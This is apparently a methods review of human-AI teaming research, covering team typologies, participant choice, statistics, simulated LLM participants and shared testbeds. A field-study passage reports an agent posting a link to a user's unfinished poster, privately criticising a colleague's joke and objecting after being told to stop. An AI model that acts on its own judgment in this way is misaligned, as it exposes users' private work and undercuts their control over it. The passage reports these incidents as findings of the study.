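Their search of three databases for that phrase returned 552 records. They removed duplicates, books and conference summaries, then papers without the phrase in the title or keywords and papers on other subjects. They also removed papers that didn't describe the team or dealt only with building an AI. Of the 119 that remained, 57 reported experiments, but four of those had no AI. The other 53 papers reported 54 studies, because one paper reported two.

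In 34 of the 54 studies in the review, one person worked with one AI. Larger teams had several people or several AIs but never both, so no study resembled an office where ten colleagues share three agents. Cooperative games were the most common task (16 studies), followed by sorting objects or images into categories (12). In 18 studies, the person's job was to accept or reject the AI's recommendation.

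### Five kinds of team

Hughes and Habli compared the teams on four features: the form of interdependence, whether members could swap roles, who led, and who communicated with whom. Studies that matched on all four formed a cluster. The five largest clusters contained 42 of the 54 studies.

| Cluster | Studies | How the team works | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | The AI advises and the person decides | A person estimates the price of a house, sees the AI's estimate and settles on a final figure |
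| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more members with different jobs work as a unit and share the lead | A person and several AI pilots fight enemy ships in the game Netrek, but only the AI pilots capture planets |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | Two members with different jobs go back and forth, with one in charge | An AI drone looks for hostages, and a person can take control of it and carries out the rescue |
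| Paired equanimity | 4 | Two members do the same job and share the lead | A person and an AI collect boxes in numerical order in the combat game Arma III |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more members do the same job and share the lead | Three or four people and an AI each answer a quiz question, then agree on one answer |

Hughes and Habli infer that findings from one cluster are unlikely to transfer to a very different one. For instance, a study of shared leadership in Rocket League offers little guidance for a pair in which the person always has the final say. The warning is sensible, but the review compares how researchers set up their teams, not what they found, so it can't show that results differ between clusters.

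Some published results suggest that the clusters are a rough guide at best. By Hughes and Habli's criteria, two Overcooked kitchens involve different types of team, because cooks can swap jobs in Cramped Room but not in Forced Coordination. Yet the agents trained by state blocking ranked first with human partners in both. Results can also differ within a cluster. With equally accurate AI assistants, people achieved synergy when they identified birds but not when they judged hotel reviews.

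The AI-assistant cluster includes CREW's agent-training experiment because Hughes and Habli coded it as turn-taking with a human leader, but few findings about trust in a medical diagnosis would help someone train an agent to bowl. To test transfer directly, researchers could keep the game the same, randomly assign teams to have a fixed leader or share leadership, and check whether another effect, such as the benefit of explanations, differs between the two groups.

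The clusters are more useful for describing what a body of evidence covers. For example, the person made the final decision in nearly all the systems behind the 2024 meta-analysis of synergy. Its negative average therefore applies mostly to AI assistants and provides little evidence about human-AI pairs that share the lead.

Only the first author screened and coded the papers, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed, but Hughes and Habli published all their codes for others to check. Their search required the exact phrase, so it missed work on "human-autonomy teams", including the Arizona experiment with the ACT-R pilot. It covered only papers from before April 2025 and missed most experiments with recent language models.

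### Students in place of sailors

Students and online workers are cheap to recruit, but they often lack the knowledge professionals use to decide when to overrule an agent. Even in the card game Hanabi, experienced players judged one agent much more harshly than novices did, so a study with only novices would have missed most of the problem with the agent.

The US Navy has few suitable sailors to spare for experiments. In *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems*, Wong, Bennett and colleagues propose using three groups of participants. Large numbers of students would help identify promising designs. Navy civilians who know the work would form the second group, and active-duty sailors would check the results. The scenarios would range from a disaster-relief exercise that anyone can see to classified scenarios from Navy training schools.

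The plan has no results yet, and its first stage could discard the wrong designs. Students might reject a terse list of mission constraints as useless even if sailors would consider it the system's best feature. Having a few sailors try the versions that students rejected would catch some of these mistakes.

### Sessions too short for habits to form

Most of these experiments lasted a day or less, too short to show how people treat an agent once the novelty has gone. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams over several weeks. Each week, the teams spent about ten minutes solving a problem by chat with Alex Ivy, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent questioned quick agreement in nine teams, while in the other eight it invited quiet members to speak and pointed out ignored contributions.

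Students rated the supportive agent less helpful than the challenging agent in every session. Teams with the supportive agent also rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first, but higher by the end. A researcher who had stopped after the first session would have preferred the challenging agent on both measures.

The crossover is uncertain because the researchers revised the agent after the first session, so the starting point comes from one version of the agent and the later points from another. Nixon and colleagues argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, since both roles changed in the same way at the same time. But loosening the restrictions may have helped the supportive agent more, because its role barred it from proposing solutions or judging ideas.

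It is also unclear whether the agent caused the improvement. Teams that found their agent less helpful tended to improve more, so students may have bonded over an agent described in one reflection as an "annoying cheerleader". A longer study could keep the agent unchanged, then remove it for the last few sessions to test whether the improvement in collaboration lasts.

### Counting teammates as separate people

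Teammates share an agent, a conversation and a result, so their answers tend to be similar. If one member of a pair has a frustrating session, the other probably does too. Treating their answers as independent counts some of the same information twice.

Suppose 40 pairs of people each work with an agent, and all 80 people rate their trust in it. Let $\rho$ measure how alike teammates' ratings are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' ratings) to 1 (identical). For $N$ people in teams of $m$, the effective sample size is

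$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation between teammates' ratings is $\rho = 0.6$, the 80 ratings contain about as much information as $80/1.6 = 50$ independent ones. If teammates always agreed, the ratings would contain only as much information as 40 independent ones. With $\rho = 0.6$, an analysis that treats the 80 people as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.26, so a difference between conditions reported as p = 0.03 should have a p-value of about 0.09.

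The formula applies when teammates are in the same condition. If one partner sees the agent's explanations and the other doesn't, similarity between partners can make the comparison more precise, because whatever they share cancels out.

Researchers can avoid the error by analysing one average per team or by using a statistical model that accounts for teams. Nixon and colleagues also shuffled the labels "supportive" and "challenging" among their 17 teams 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled labels produced a difference as large as the real one.

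### Many measures and few teams

Chat logs and surveys can easily yield 20 measures of teamwork. If an agent affects none of them and the measures are independent, the probability of at least one significant result at the usual 5 per cent level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent.

Having few teams makes significant effects look larger than they are. With nine teams in one condition and eight in the other, a difference has to reach about one standard deviation to be significant in an ordinary test, so any significant difference will look large even if the true effect is small. In the Alex Ivy study, the significant differences between the two roles range from 1.09 to 1.57 standard deviations, and a larger study could well find smaller differences.

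The usual remedy is to name one or two main outcomes before collecting data and treat any other finding as a hypothesis to test in the next study. Nixon and colleagues acknowledge that they found and tested their patterns in the same data, and they call for a preregistered study to confirm them.

### Agents replaced before publication

Recruitment, analysis and peer review often take longer than the time between one model's release and the next, so a finding that depends on a model's particular mistakes may be out of date by the time it is published. For example, people who learned to doubt GPT-4o's judgement of pictures would have to relearn how much to trust a model that judges pictures well.

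Naming the exact model and publishing its instructions lets readers see what was tested, and shareable configuration files make the study easier to run again. Researchers can also plan for the model's replacement by testing a weak and a strong model from the start. If an agent that speaks first sways people equally with both models, the effect is more likely to hold for the next release, whereas an effect found only with the weak model probably won't last.

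Recording how the agent behaved also helps. The platform in the Alex Ivy study held the agent to about 30 per cent of the turns in a conversation. Researchers who repeat the study with a newer model can keep that share the same, so they don't mistake a more talkative agent for a more capable one.

### An agent that joined real teams

Laboratory teams are often strangers who meet once, do one task and have nothing to hide from the agent. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) used interviews to study an agent that joined existing teams in a large technology company. All the paper's authors work at Google, and some built the agent, but separate researchers conducted and analysed the interviews.

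More than 20 teams used the agent, Team Agent, over five months. It could read their chats and documents, remember things about each team, and act without being asked, for instance by filing a bug report or scheduling a meeting. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams in June and July 2026.

Many of the complaints concerned timing. During a lively chat debate, the agent suggested a meeting to two people who were happy to keep chatting. It turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. One morning, developers arrived to find a string of comments about supposed contradictions between documents that were only older and newer versions. But the agent also politely moved a long exchange out of a channel with 1,500 members, and it found a design document that a team had lost in its chat a month earlier.

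Setting permissions was not enough to protect privacy. One user told colleagues she was looking forward to showing them a poster, and the agent posted the link to her unfinished version, which was in a shared folder. The developers had stopped the agent from using private conversations in group chats, but one user wanted it to act on information given in confidence without repeating it, as a good programme manager would. Another described moving sensitive discussions about hiring to a place the agent couldn't see.

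Users also disagreed about what the agent was entitled to do. It privately criticised the tone of someone's sarcastic joke, which alarmed a colleague, and another user felt obliged to be positive all the time. But an engineering lead who publicly told the agent to stop talking was impressed when it objected in a private message. One user noticed a "bystander effect", where colleagues said nothing after the agent reacted to a request for help because they assumed somebody was dealing with it.

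A two-player game between strangers could not have revealed most of this, because it has no unfinished posters, hiring decisions or colleagues to interrupt. But the interviews can't show how common the problems were, because the researchers deliberately chose people with contrasting opinions, and eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less. The study also had no comparison teams. One user suspected that his team had begun to chat less because of the agent, but nobody measured whether the team was chatting less. Employees of a technology company may also tolerate an experimental agent better than most people would.

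Researchers could test the bystander effect by withholding the agent's reaction from a random half of requests for help and timing the first human reply to each request. If people answered sooner when the agent did not react, its reactions were discouraging them from answering.

Researchers can also supplement people's accounts of their work with records of what they did. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a study of a small scientific team between March and June 2026, using interviews, five observed working sessions and a selection of chat transcripts. The study had only four participants, so it can't establish how often anything happens, but the researchers could compare what people said about their work with how they did it.

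### Language models as simulated participants

Real participants are expensive, so some researchers replace them with language models prompted to act like people. These models resemble the human proxies in Overcooked, but they can also talk and fill in questionnaires.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a project that repeated 156 published experiments with simulated participants. Depending on the model, the simulations reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects. They also gave significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant with people. If one model had both rates, its significant results would be worthless as evidence of a human effect, because they would be about as likely without one as with one. The two figures may come from different models, and some of the original studies may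 have missed real effects, but the false positives are still a serious problem.

*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that GPT-4 reproduced only 46 to 63 per cent of interaction effects in research of this kind. Team experiments often depend on interactions, such as whether an AI helps less when a human colleague is present.

#### Customers who are too easy to please

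Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 451 people with 31 models as customers of the same AI agent in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave too much information at once, and tended to change course without objecting when the agent made a mistake. This made the agent look more successful than it was with real customers. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

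Simulated partners like these would be a poor way to test the tile puzzle, because a simulated Helper might describe the whole pattern clearly in its first message. The researcher would then learn little about how people and an agent recover from a misunderstanding.

The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so an agent could pass a simulated test and still serve them badly.

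#### Reliance and negotiation

Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used language models in place of people to try to reproduce an experiment in which participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. When the AI sounded sure about a college mathematics question, people relied on it 90 per cent of the time, while one small model did so 5 per cent of the time and another 95 per cent.

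The most accurate simulation differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. It predicted differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, with an error of 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subjects gave an error of 4.6. The simulations used older open models. A leading 2026 model might do better, but researchers would have to check it against people before relying on it.

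Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, ran 2,000 conversations between GPT-4o agents and simulated users, then gave 290 people the same kinds of task. In simulated job negotiations, the user's personality had the strongest effects. With real people, the agent's characteristics had more influence, especially whether it revealed its reasoning. Part of this difference may come from the sample, since the researchers made half of the simulated users low in agreeableness, while only 25 of the 290 people counted as low.

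#### When simulation helps

Simulation is good for finding faults in a study before people take part. If a simulated participant gets stuck on a page with no button to leave it, a real one would too. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses the models' written reasoning to check whether people from different groups might interpret a question differently. A run that finds no faults is less conclusive, because a model may understand instructions that would confuse tired people.

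A simulation can also make a human study more precise without replacing it. In the simplest version of what Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{S}_{\text{large}} + (\bar{H} - \bar{S}_{\text{matched}}),$$

where $\bar{S}_{\text{large}}$ is the average of a large simulated sample, $\bar{H}$ the average of the real participants, and $\bar{S}_{\text{matched}}$ the average of simulations of those same participants. Suppose 1,000 simulated people give an agent an average trust rating of 6.0. Fifty real people give it 4.8, and simulations of those fifty give it 5.9. The simulation is 1.1 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 6.0 − 1.1 = 4.9.

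The estimate gains precision only if the simulated ratings rise and fall with those of the real people they imitate. It also needs human data from the same situation, because a correction based on surveys of individuals wouldn't show how three colleagues respond to an agent that interrupts them. There is even less evidence on simulations of whole teams. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* asked 12 users whether its software was easy to use and its teams believable, but didn't compare the simulated teams with real ones.

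Simulated participants can't replace people in a study that draws conclusions about people, such as how much they trust an agent or whether they work better with it. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that the models needn't resemble people if the study is about how the models themselves behave.

### Shared methods and the cost of fixing them too early

Hughes and Habli offer a checklist of 12 questions for describing a team, including its goal, each member's role, who leads and how long the team lasts. Answering them would take a researcher a few minutes and make studies easier to compare. But the checklist omits the model's name and version, the instructions given to the model, the participants' experience and the number of sessions. Without these details, a reader can identify the type of team but can't judge whether the result is likely to apply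 elsewhere.

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* proposes that researchers also share testbeds with interchangeable parts, templates for describing studies, and a library of reusable ways to divide work between people and machines, such as leaving moral decisions to the person. One existing testbed, set in a warehouse, lets researchers change a robot's reliability, its appearance and how it responds after failing someone. The robot can apologise, deny the fault, promise to do better, explain the failure or do nothing. Similar studies of broken trust have used a shooting game and a search-and-rescue task, so it is unclear whether their results differ because of the robot's response or the game.

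Sharing data from every trial would help even when the tasks differ. Wang and Hu could not replay the original reliance experiment exactly, because its published record contained 15 average rates but not the participants' individual choices. They also couldn't tell how similar each person's choices were to one another, which they needed to know to calculate the uncertainty. A file with one row per decision, including codes for the person and the team, would have solved both problems. Such data could also clear up discrepancies in published accounts. For example, Cohen and colleagues report 2,000 simulated conversations, but the design they describe has 100 combinations with ten conversations each, which makes 1,000. Workplace chats are harder to share, because colleagues may recognise one another even without names.

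#### Varying several things at once

Most experiments change one feature of the agent and keep everything else fixed, so they can't show whether that feature's effect depends on the rest. A factorial design changes several features independently. Suppose researchers have 64 teams and want to test five features, such as whether the agent speaks first and whether it explains itself. With two versions of each feature, there are $2^5 = 32$ combinations, so each gets two teams.

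To estimate the effect of speaking first, the researchers compare the 32 teams whose agent speaks first with the 32 whose agent doesn't. They use the same 64 teams to estimate the effects of the other four features. If they instead changed one feature at a time, they would need six groups of 10 or 11 teams, including one with no changes, and each comparison would use only about 21 teams.

The factorial design can also show whether speaking first has a different effect when the agent explains itself. But the estimate of that difference has twice the standard error of the estimate for a single feature, so the researchers would need four times as many teams to make it equally precise. If they added a second task and varied the task like any other feature, they could test directly whether a result carries over from one task to the other.

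#### What a standard can lock in

A shared task makes results comparable, but it also encourages researchers to build agents for that task. Researchers have years of comparable scores from Overcooked, but it turned out to be a flawed test of coordination. If every laboratory had been required to use it, fewer people might have looked for a better one.

Reporting rules are easier to change than a platform that dozens of studies depend on, so it makes sense to agree on them first. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* also recommends settling the requirements for a common platform before building it. Those requirements would have to stay open to revision, because a list based on laboratory games would probably have included scores, trust ratings and response times, but not whether colleagues had moved their conversations somewhere the agent couldn't read them.
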